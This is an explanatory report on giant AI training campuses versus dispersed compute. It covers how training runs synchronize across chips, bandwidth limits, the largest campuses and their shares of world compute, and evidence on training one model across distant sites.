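# Gigawatt AI training campuses and geographically dispersed compute: which is harder to destroy, seize or govern?

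## What is the difference between a giant training campus and dispersed compute?

An AI training campus is a group of adjoining data center buildings where developers train large AI models, with a shared power supply and a fast internal network. The largest campuses hold hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and draw as much electricity as a city. "Compute" means both the chips and the amount of calculation they do. In dispersed compute, similar chips work together on one model from sites that may be hundreds or thousands of kilometers apart. How far apart the chips can be depends on how much data they must exchange during training.

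### A training run, step by step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights or parameters, that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts those numbers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about four characters in English. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, divide each training step into four phases:

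1. In the forward pass, the model takes in some text and predicts the next token at every position.
2. In the backward pass, the chips compute how the error in those predictions would change if each weight changed slightly. The results are the gradients, one value for every weight.
3. The chips add up gradients from many portions of text until they have covered a whole batch, typically one to ten million tokens.
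4. An optimization algorithm shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and the next step starts from the new weights.

One training batch for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would hold 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, at about 125,000 tokens each. Batches have grown since then, and the research institute Epoch AI puts the batch size of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, at 63 million tokens. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a count of about 235,000 weight updates for that model's training.

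No single chip can do this work. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and the gradients and other working data used in training raise the total to four to ten times that. A high-end chip holds tens or at most hundreds of gigabytes. A single chip would also be too slow. Avesani and colleagues estimate that it would need more than three years to train a model of only 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

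Developers therefore split the job, and the simplest split is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. After the backward pass, the copies have different gradients because they have seen different text. The groups then synchronize through an operation called AllReduce, which combines all the gradients and returns the result to every group, so that each copy makes the same update. Since there is one gradient value per weight, the data in each exchange is about as large as the model itself, or 200 gigabytes in the example above.

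Data parallelism communicates only once per update, which makes it the natural candidate for training across long distances. Other methods of dividing the work among chips need more frequent communication. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside a single layer of the model, and its chips must combine results several times per layer in both the forward and backward passes. Operators usually keep those chips inside one server, where the links are fastest. Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to different chips, which send intermediate results to one another. *Agora* (2026), a paper on pretraining over the internet with open participation, observes that the choice among these methods depends less on computing power than on the steep drop in bandwidth from one level of the network to the next.

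With all these methods, no copy in standard training can begin the next step until the exchange is complete, so the slowest machine sets the pace and a single failure can halt the whole run. Engineers measure the effect as goodput, the share of a cluster's time spent on useful training steps. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, reports a simulation in which each chip failed once a year on average. Goodput was 72 percent for 150,000 chips training in lockstep with no way to continue without the broken ones.

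### Bandwidth and latency

Two properties of a connection determine how long an exchange takes. Latency is the time a signal needs to arrive, and bandwidth is the amount of data the connection carries per second. Roughly:

time to synchronize ≈ latency + (data to send ÷ bandwidth)

Bandwidth constrains dispersed training more than latency does. Light in optical fiber covers a kilometer in about five microseconds, so a fiber network 4,800 kilometers long, the example in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, has a latency of about 24 milliseconds, which is small beside a training step that lasts several seconds. But sending 200 gigabytes of gradients one way over a good business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 160 seconds. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, plain data parallelism would need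 about eight days for each update of a model like DeepSeek v3, and some 5,000 years for the whole run.

Even much shorter delays can slow training severely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that in a run like the one behind Meta's Llama model, the chips must combine gradients every 6.2 seconds. If each transfer took 60 seconds and the chips sat idle meanwhile, training would take about ten times as long. Operators can reduce the idle time by sending data during the next calculation, but only up to a point. Beyond that, they must either increase the connection's bandwidth, usually with dedicated fiber, or send less data, as in DiLoCo, a family of methods in which sites train separately for many steps between synchronizations.

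The distance between machines, then, makes rather little difference to training. A campus differs from dispersed compute mostly in the capacity of the links between its machines, and an operator can buy more capacity.

### Units of compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, which the EU's AI Act defines as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Computers usually store numbers with fractions as floating-point numbers. FLOP measure the total work in a training run, and some laws use that total to set a compute threshold, above which a legal duty applies.

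An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database calculates a site's H100-equivalents by dividing the peak 8-bit operations per second of its chips by 1.979 × 10^15, the figure for one H100. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The total computation a site performs also depends on how long and how fast its chips run. For example, 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days at 30 percent of peak speed perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

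Neither unit measures how the chips are connected. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents in one building count the same as a hundred thousand spread across ten thousand basements, though only those in the building could be used for ordinary pretraining.

### Three kinds of work

The need for communication also varies with the stage of a model's life.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Every forward pass is followed by a backward pass, and every batch ends with a data exchange about as large as the model. This stage places the heaviest load on the network, and all the delays calculated above are for pretraining.

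In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, a reward function scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Forward passes can outnumber backward passes by a thousand to one, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). The machines that generate attempts send back only text and scores, but they need regular copies of the new weights. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that sending even a small model of 8 billion parameters over a decentralized network took more than 100 seconds.

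Inference, which means running a finished model, does not change the model's weights, so separate copies do not need to synchronize. Each copy needs enough memory to hold the model and a connection to receive questions and send answers. Kryś and colleagues note that one Apple M3 Ultra machine with 512 gigabytes of memory can run the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

People tend to overlook the weight transfers in reinforcement learning. *RollArt* (2025) contrasts the many gigabytes in each new set of weights with the kilobytes to a few megabytes in each exchange between a model and the environment in which it attempts a task. Reinforcement learning is easier to disperse than pretraining, but the trainer still needs a good outbound connection to send the weights.

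### Four arrangements

"Dispersed" covers several quite different things. The table sets a single campus beside three ways of spreading the same work.

| Arrangement | Number of sites | Connection | Who can give orders | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campus | One | Fast internal network | The operator, and any tenant within its contract | Anyone with satellite images or building permits |
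| Several campuses of one operator | A few to a few dozen | Dedicated fiber | The operator, for all sites at once | As for one campus, plus anyone who follows fiber construction |
| Many small sites of one operator | Dozens or more | Ordinary connections between data centers | The operator, for all sites at once | Chip sellers and cloud companies through their records; outsiders easily miss single sites |
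| A network of many owners | Tens to thousands | Ordinary internet | Each owner for its own machines; whoever coordinates the run for what enters the model | Participants, and the public if the network is open; the buildings are hard to pick out |

Outsiders can recognize a large site from above by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. The diesel generators also normally require an air quality permit, which local governments often publish. Using such evidence, Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Some of the remaining compute is missing because the database focuses on large sites and on the United States, not because it is hidden. But sites below 100 megawatts do go undetected, and together they could hold a good deal of compute.

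The least tested of the four arrangements is many small sites on ordinary connections. The nearest public example, still far from dozens of inconspicuous buildings, is a 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four US regions of its own network. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives the bandwidth between those regions as 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can more or less supply.

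Training networks with many owners exist, at modest scale. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model whose training anyone with suitable hardware, normally at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, could join without approval and leave at any time. Earlier training runs over the internet had admitted only participants on an approved list. Although many people owned the chips, the network still had some central points. A validator scored the contributions in every round and selected the ones that counted, and all contributions passed through storage at a single company, Cloudflare, at addresses that every participant could see.

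### Distance and ownership

The table mixes how far apart the machines are with how many parties own or control them, though the two vary independently. Kryś and colleagues plot training runs on these two axes. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had one coordinating party and one location. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had one party and several locations, but the company has not published the distances between them. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, had many contributors in many places. No known training run has had many parties with their chips in one place, though it is physically possible.

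Writers often blur the distinction between two kinds of dispersed training. Kryś and colleagues reserve "distributed" for many sites under one coordinator and "decentralised" for community contributions without a coordinator, while Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both. Plainer terms are "multi-site training" and "internet training". Multi-site training means training one model across several large sites run by one operator. Internet training means training one model on machines joined by ordinary internet connections, often with many owners.

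How hard compute is to destroy depends mainly on where it is, while how hard it is to govern depends mainly on who owns it. A missile, a flood or a cut power line acts on a place. If one company runs twenty sites, an attacker has twenty targets, but a regulator can still deal with one head office. If a hundred owners keep their chips in a single hall, one fire could destroy everything, but a government would have to deal with a hundred parties.

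The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the news site Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, that fears about dispersal were overstated. They argued that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply the compute for a leading model, even if training were spread across many locations. Governments could track those companies through chip purchases and cloud records. Their argument concerns multi-site training by large firms and has little bearing on a network of a thousand owners.

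The owner of a site is often not its user. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The owner can cut off the machines while the customer directs the training run, and outsiders may not know who the customer is.

Three questions about dispersed compute follow:

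- **Destroy:** does spreading chips over many sites let a training program survive the loss of some of them, much as defense in depth (defense by successive positions) lets a state lose ground without losing a war?
- **Seize:** is it harder for a thief, a rival state or an occupying army to take the chips or copy the weights, when data parallelism puts a full copy of the model at every site?
- **Govern:** can a government still find out who is training what, impose conditions and stop a run, once the machines no longer stand in a few conspicuous places or belong to a few well-known companies?

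## Why do AI companies build a few giant campuses?

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI campus now operating. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts, ahead of every other known site on both measures. The megawatt figure is IT power, which covers only the computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent.

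The table separates what is running from what companies still have to build. The planned power figures come mainly from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

| Campus | Owner of the chips | Operating (H100-equivalents; IT power) | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000; 1,246 MW | 1,824,000; 1,531 MW in early 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000; 824 MW | At full planned size |
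| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000; 1,037 MW | About 1.7 million; 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000; 676 MW | About 1 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000; 636 MW | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 446,000; 369 MW (July) | 4,528,000; 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | None | About 3.7 million; 1,632 MW in 2028 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000; 170 MW | 141,000; 351 MW in early 2028 |

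Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so the order of sites close in size could easily be wrong. The ranking also depends on what counts as one site. Epoch AI generally counts buildings as one site if they are less than 10 kilometers apart. The newsletter article *Data Centers 2026* describes a ranking that counts whole clusters of campuses, in which Google's sites around Omaha and Columbus rank highest.

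### A record that doubles every seven months

According to Epoch AI, the largest site in August 2024 was a Google data center in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis campuses, passed it within weeks and had 200,000 by February 2025. New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, reached 300,000 that June, and Fairwater Atlanta reached 370,000 in October. New Carlisle and Prometheus then alternated as the largest site until May 2026, when Prometheus had about 760,000. A month later, Colossus 2 doubled to 1.1 million.

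The computing capacity of the record sites grew 3.3-fold per year up to May 2026, doubling every seven months, according to a line fitted to only ten uncertain data points. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data within its error margins, the growth rate mostly fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold per year, a doubling time of five to ten months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power doubles more slowly, about every ten months. Computing capacity grows faster than power because chips improve, providing roughly 1.4 times as much computation per megawatt each year.

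Forecasts for individual sites have a poor record. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would pass one gigawatt of total power in February 2026 and Abilene in July. Colossus 2 reached that level around June. Abilene reached it at the start of November, judging by the capacity increases in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Prometheus was due to have a million H100-equivalents by October but still had 770,000 in late November. For Amazon's campus in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's June data showed 510,000 H100-equivalents by September 2026, but Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, updated in July, moves that date to early 2028.

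Some planned campuses have also shrunk, so the table's projected column is best read as a list of intentions. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts of total power for the Wisconsin site by late 2027. The current projection is about 2.7 gigawatts, including cooling, by the second quarter of 2028. In October 2026, Epoch AI also cut its projection for a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, probably Meta's, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million.

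Even with the delays, these sites are built quickly. Epoch AI's 2025 figures, some of them projections at the time, gave 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power. Colossus 2 reached that level less than 16 months after land clearing began in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Such dates are approximate because Epoch AI assumes by default that a site starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

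A gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion in Epoch AI's cost model. At that rate, Colossus 2 has cost about $47 billion so far. For comparison, Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF, expects the 14 largest listed data center operators to spend nearly $750 billion this year. Servers and networking equipment account for $26 billion of the cost per gigawatt, and buildings, land and utility works account for the other $12 billion. About two thirds of the cost of a campus is therefore equipment that would cost much the same anywhere, so any savings from building in one place have to come mostly from the remaining third.

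### Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, runs on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts and $6.4 billion. It has about 14 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 5.5 percent of its computing capacity, because its Ascend chips deliver less than half as much computation per megawatt as Colossus 2's chips.

Construction at Horinger has also been slower. Crews began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. Epoch AI expects the campus to have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when several American campuses should have more than ten times as many.

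Horinger may not be the largest Chinese site, since Epoch AI's June data listed Alibaba's Zhangbei campus at about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together held roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (according to a *New York Times* article quoted in the chip newsletter *Weekly*), fewer than Colossus 2 alone holds today.

### Shares of world compute

A campus with 1.5 million H100-equivalents has only a few percent of the world's compute. Nobody publishes an exact count of the chips in operation, but there are two ways to estimate it.

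One way to estimate the world's operating AI compute is to project from an earlier count. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating if installation takes three months. The world stock tripled in 2025. If it has kept tripling each year, about 44 million are operating in early December 2026. If growth has slowed to a doubling each year, about 30 million are.

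The other way to estimate the total starts from the sites Epoch AI tracks. In late November, its database covered 99 data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest have about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Because the full set includes older chips, assuming 1,000 per megawatt gives about 16 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks the database covers 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, so the world total would be about 34 million.

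The five largest campuses together hold 4.85 million H100-equivalents. The next five are less certain because some of the figures are months old, but they are probably Fairwater Wisconsin, DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, Colossus 1, Google's site at Pryor in Oklahoma, and Lake Mariner in New York State. These hold about 1.8 million, bringing the total for all ten to roughly 6.7 million.

| World stock | Basis | Largest campus | Ten largest |
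|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | Stock doubling since the end of 2025 | 5% | 22% |
| 34 million | Coverage of the database | 4% | 20% |
| 44 million | Stock tripling since the end of 2025 | 3% | 15% |

Errors in the campus figures would not change the share of the ten largest much. If every site from sixth to tenth place were as big as Fairwater Atlanta, the ten would hold 8.7 million, or 20 to 29 percent. The coverage estimate is less certain, ranging from 30 to 79 percent. At 30 percent, the world stock would be about 52 million and the share of the ten largest 13 percent. At 79 percent, the stock would be only 20 million, which is hard to believe because buyers had already received that many by the end of 2025.

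Around four fifths of the world's AI compute is outside the ten largest campuses. At the end of 2025 the largest campus was New Carlisle, with about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 percent of the 16 million then operating worldwide. The largest campus's share is not clearly rising, because compute at whichever campus is largest grows 3.3-fold a year while the world total grows about threefold.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

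A single developer can also depend heavily on one or two sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. SpaceXAI used about 615,000 H100-equivalents, and its two Memphis campuses held about 550,000, or nearly 90 percent. New Carlisle's capacity equaled about 40 percent of the compute Anthropic used. Losing Memphis or New Carlisle would have barely reduced the world's compute, but it would have been disastrous for the developer that relied on it.

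### Why build in one place?

AI companies build giant campuses partly because the network inside a campus lets an operator use every method of dividing a model among chips, including tensor parallelism. Keeping the largest training runs in one place may soon require very big campuses. In late 2025 Epoch AI projected that, on current trends, the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, which is more than any campus operating today could hold.

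A single campus is also simpler to engineer. According to Epoch AI, every long link between distant sites is one more thing that can fail, and training across them makes the software for saving progress, scheduling work and synchronizing more complex. Each site also needs its own permits, under local rules, and its own supply of materials and skilled workers. Fiber between the sites needs more permits still, especially where it crosses state lines, though the network would add less than 1 percent to construction costs in a 10-gigawatt design that Epoch AI worked out.

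A campus can also run every training method that works across distant sites, plus those that need too much communication to be spread out. Developers are putting more of their compute into reinforcement learning and generating training data, which are both easier to split up, so recent trends favor dispersal. But a new technique could reverse this, and a company that had spent tens of billions on scattered buildings would be stuck with them.

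These are good reasons, but they apply mainly to pretraining, and the giant campuses do a lot of other work. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference. The network therefore cannot fully explain why the sites are so large. Epoch AI's forecast suggests another reason: companies will try to get as much power as they can at each site and spread out only when they have to.

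### Limits on power at one place

A lack of power at any one site is the most common reason companies are forced to spread their computing across several. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said in 2024 that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five gigawatts would "take some work". Epoch AI looked for American gas plants with spare capacity, and the best one it found, in Maryland, had about 800 megawatts. Far more power is available in smaller amounts across many sites. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the existing US grid could take 76 gigawatts of new data centers if they cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year, when demand peaks.

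A second problem is the wait for a grid connection. Requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months, while even the slowest campus in Epoch AI's 2025 data took about 43 months to go from the start of construction to a full gigawatt. A developer who waits for the grid can therefore have a finished building before it has a connection.

Utilities have their own reasons to avoid one enormous customer. If demand for AI falls, or a young company like OpenAI goes bankrupt, the utility is left with power lines and plants that it built for a single buyer. Capacity built for several smaller sites in different regions is easier to resell. A very large load can also destabilize the grid, particularly when its consumption swings, which happens more in research and in serving customers than in training. Transmission lines also limit a campus's size, but the highest-capacity corridors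 in the United States carry 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, well above the demand of any campus in the table.

Developers have avoided part of this problem by generating their own electricity. SpaceXAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts about 1.3 gigawatts of gas and battery capacity for that campus and no grid supply. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes plans, as of April 2026, for about two gigawatts of on-site gas power at each of two sites for Stargate, a $500 billion program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Generating power on site probably raises the cost, but it removes much of the pressure to spread out, at least for campuses of a few gigawatts.

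Gas turbines do not reduce local opposition. Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of the Stargate sites, has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed the Stargate site in Michigan. Baxtel's *xAI* reports that the Memphis city council voted 7 to 5 on October 6, 2026 to postpone, for the second time, a decision on a 12-month moratorium on new data centers. Opposition does not obviously favor dispersal, because a company with ten smaller sites may annoy fewer people at each one but has to win over ten towns.

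### From one site to several

Abilene, Texas, is the clearest case of a company moving planned capacity elsewhere. OpenAI had intended to expand the campus there from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts of total power, but it dropped the expansion and directed that capacity to other locations. Microsoft has since taken the adjacent 900 megawatts. OpenAI's compute will therefore be more spread out, but an attacker would still find about as much compute in the area as under the original plan, now divided between two companies.

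Stargate has seven sites in the United States, with more than 9 gigawatts planned in total and no more than 2.2 at any one site. Only the Abilene site was operating in April 2026, at 0.6 gigawatts. The Shackelford County site is just across the county line from Abilene.

Anthropic has spread its computing across several sites by renting. Besides New Carlisle, it uses Lake Mariner, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. It did not have to build any of these sites, no single company owns them all, and they contain different chips, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

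For now, most companies with several campuses can give each one a different job, such as training a model at one and serving customers from another. But Epoch AI expects that at around 10 gigawatts, developers will prefer to link sites, each between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts, into one cluster.

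## Can one model be trained across distant sites joined by dedicated fiber?

One model can, in principle, be trained across distant sites joined by dedicated fiber. Epoch AI has designed such a run in detail, and tests on a few thousand chips suggest that distance slows training only slightly. But no company has publicly shown that it pretrained a leading model across regions hundreds of kilometers apart.

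### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's design places data centers beside 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and joins them with a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber. Their combined 10 gigawatts would run and cool about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, or 3.7 million chips. In 100 days at 30 percent of peak speed, the chips would perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest training run at the time.

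The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of the network, in this case 4 trillion parameters. The amount of computation depends on those 4 trillion, but the sites have to synchronize all 72 trillion. As a stress test, Epoch AI assumed that the whole cluster would do only pretraining. A real cluster would probably spend much of its time on reinforcement learning and generating data, which need less communication.

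The sites use data parallelism, each processing a share of every batch in proportion to its chips and passing its gradients around the ring. How long a site can calculate between exchanges depends on the batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to shift the weights, but beyond a "critical batch size" extra tokens add little. Research by Bergsma and colleagues suggests that this size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. Epoch AI extrapolates from their results to 1.1 billion tokens, and the rest is arithmetic:

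| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion | 1.8 million |
| Time per batch | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Time allowed for synchronization | 5% of the time per batch | about 240 ms, which Epoch AI rounds to 250 |
| Latency around the ring | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | 24 ms |
| Data on each link, in each direction | 72 trillion gradients × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
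| Time to send it | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second | 192 ms |
| Total synchronization time | 24 ms + 192 ms | 216 ms |

A petabit is a million gigabits. If the chips sat idle during every exchange, the 5 percent allowance would add five days to the 100 days of training. Switching equipment at the 23 sites adds less than a millisecond of delay.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but companies already plan for such speeds on land. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) mentions 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of its data center regions but does not give the distance between them.

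### What the network costs

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for burying the fiber along highways and $120 million for switches. The data center buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion.

The network estimate is probably too low. Besides fiber and switches, a long-distance route needs amplifiers every 60 to 100 kilometers and a transponder at each end of every channel, according to *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024). A transponder prepares the signal for the long-distance line and costs far more than its equivalent inside a data center. Epoch AI leaves out amplifiers, which it thinks would add less than $5 million, and has no separate item for transponders. At 800 gigabits per second per channel, the ring would need about 345,000 transponders, so every $1,000 in the price of each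 adds about $345 million.

Even if transponders cost $10,000 each, the network would cost less than 2 percent as much as the buildings and racks. Patel told Transformer that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. Those deals cover much more than one training run, but spending that much on Epoch AI's ring would add only about 4 percent to the cost of the buildings and racks.

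### The assumptions that carry the result

The batch size matters most. With DeepSeek v3's batch of 63 million tokens, the same run would need 32 million updates, one every 0.27 seconds. The 5 percent limit on delay would then be 14 milliseconds, which is less than the latency of the ring, so extra bandwidth could not keep the delay within the limit. With Epoch AI's 6-petabit links, the run would take about 180 days instead of 100. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) puts the critical batch size of recent models at tens of millions of tokens. Epoch AI's much larger batch size depends on a training dataset nearly 70 times the size of the 30 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth.

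A larger model trained on less data would need more bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes 500 training tokens per active parameter, in line with recent open models. Under an older rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model about five times as large, and the links would have to carry roughly 11 petabits per second. That would make the network more expensive but would not rule out the run.

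Epoch AI also makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the chips wait for the whole exchange. In practice, they can send the gradients of the last layers while still calculating those of the earlier ones. Perfect overlap between communication and calculation would cut the required bandwidth to about 0.24 petabits per second. No real run would achieve that, but some overlap would make a slower network usable. With no overlap, links of 1 petabit per second, which Patel and colleagues thought reasonable between regions, would lengthen the run by about a quarter.

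Epoch AI is more optimistic about reliability and expects about one retransmission per exchange, which would add about a millisecond. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, report that packet loss between Meta's regions is more than 20 times as high as inside a building. They also cite research on long-distance networks in which the slowest 1 percent of messages take 10 to 100 times as long as typical ones. Every site has to wait for the slowest message, and Epoch AI's schedule has only about 24 milliseconds to spare.

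It is also unclear whether data parallelism is the best way to split training between sites. Li and colleagues compared it with pipeline parallelism, which puts successive layers of the model in different places, on clusters joined by a link that could carry only a sixteenth of the data their chips could send. Data parallelism between the clusters was 28 percent faster for an ordinary model with 17 billion parameters, but the pipeline was 49 percent faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts. This is because the gradients grow with the number of experts, while the data passing between layers does not. These tests used at most 128 chips, so they are a weak guide to a run with millions. If an operator ran a pipeline between sites, each site would hold only part of the model, and losing a site would halt the run unless the operator had a spare copy of its layers.

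### Tests over long distances

In 2025, Nvidia ran the public test closest to Epoch AI's design. It trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in an Oracle data center in Chicago, then repeated the run with half the chips in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel there and back. The chips ran at 49 percent of their peak speed when split between the two sites, compared with 51 percent in Chicago alone, so the divided cluster kept over 96 percent of its single-site throughput.

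The software kept most of the traffic off the long link. It added up the gradients within each data center, exchanged only the sums between sites, and then distributed the result locally. It also split the sums into pieces and sent them while the chips kept calculating.

Nvidia's test is good evidence that latency at such distances is tolerable. Patel and colleagues had warned a year earlier that a coast-to-coast round trip of 43 milliseconds would be hard to overcome in synchronous training, but the delay matters little when it is short compared with the time per batch. The test is weaker evidence about bandwidth, since Nvidia did not publish the link's capacity. It also used only two sites and less than a thousandth of the chips in Epoch AI's 23-site design, and Nvidia reported the divided run's speed but not its duration.

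China Telecom had a similar result over a shorter distance. It trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips joined by 120 kilometers of fiber, at over 95 percent of single-site efficiency, according to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*.

### Leading models, nearby buildings

By 2023, Google was training a leading model, Gemini Ultra, across several sites. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the model was trained "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites" for reasons of space, power and the ability to keep going if one location had a problem. Google used data parallelism between groups of 4,096 chips and kept several copies of the model's state in memory, so that it could restart from an intact copy after a hardware failure. Goodput, the share of time spent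 on useful computation, rose from 85 to 97 percent on its largest job.

Kurian would not say how many sites there were, and Google has not disclosed the distances between them, which may have been short. Patel and colleagues describe two groups of Google campuses, one around Columbus, Ohio, and one around Omaha. In the Omaha group, three sites are about 24 kilometers apart and a fourth, in Lincoln, is about 80 kilometers away. Google's software could then divide a synchronous run among campuses within one such region. Epoch AI guesses that Google used two to four neighboring buildings for Gemini 2.5, perhaps all on one campus.

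Li and colleagues write that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and has run jobs on 100,000 chips across several buildings since Llama 4. Ninety-nine percent of messages between those buildings arrive within 85 microseconds. Light in fiber covers about 17 kilometers in that time, so the buildings cannot be much farther apart. For longer distances, Meta has so far relied on simulations and on a test cluster with up to 500 kilometers of fiber wound on spools.

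Meta also trained its newest leading model, Muse Wonder, at a single site, using several connected buildings in New Albany, Ohio, Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus*. Goodput was over 85 percent in pretraining and over 90 percent in reinforcement learning. Interruptions occurred about once every 47,000 chip-hours, which would mean every 28 minutes for a job on 100,000 chips. Long-distance links would add failures of their own.

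### Announced capabilities

Microsoft has come closest to building the kind of network that Epoch AI describes. Its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 1,100 kilometers apart, and a dedicated optical network, the AI WAN, connects them to each other and to older Microsoft supercomputers.

Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports Microsoft's claim that it laid about 120,000 miles of new fiber in the United States in a year. If that figure counts each strand separately, as telecom figures usually do, it is about a sixth of the fiber in Epoch AI's ring.

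A network may be able to carry a joint training run without anyone having done one. Data Center Frontier reports that pretraining typically stays at one Fairwater site, while reinforcement learning, data generation and evaluation can go to another. An AI model helped write the article, so it deserves some caution, but other evidence supports it. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1, the basis of its own trillion-parameter model, on 8,192 chips in one "logical cluster at one site", according to the technical notes *MAI 1*.

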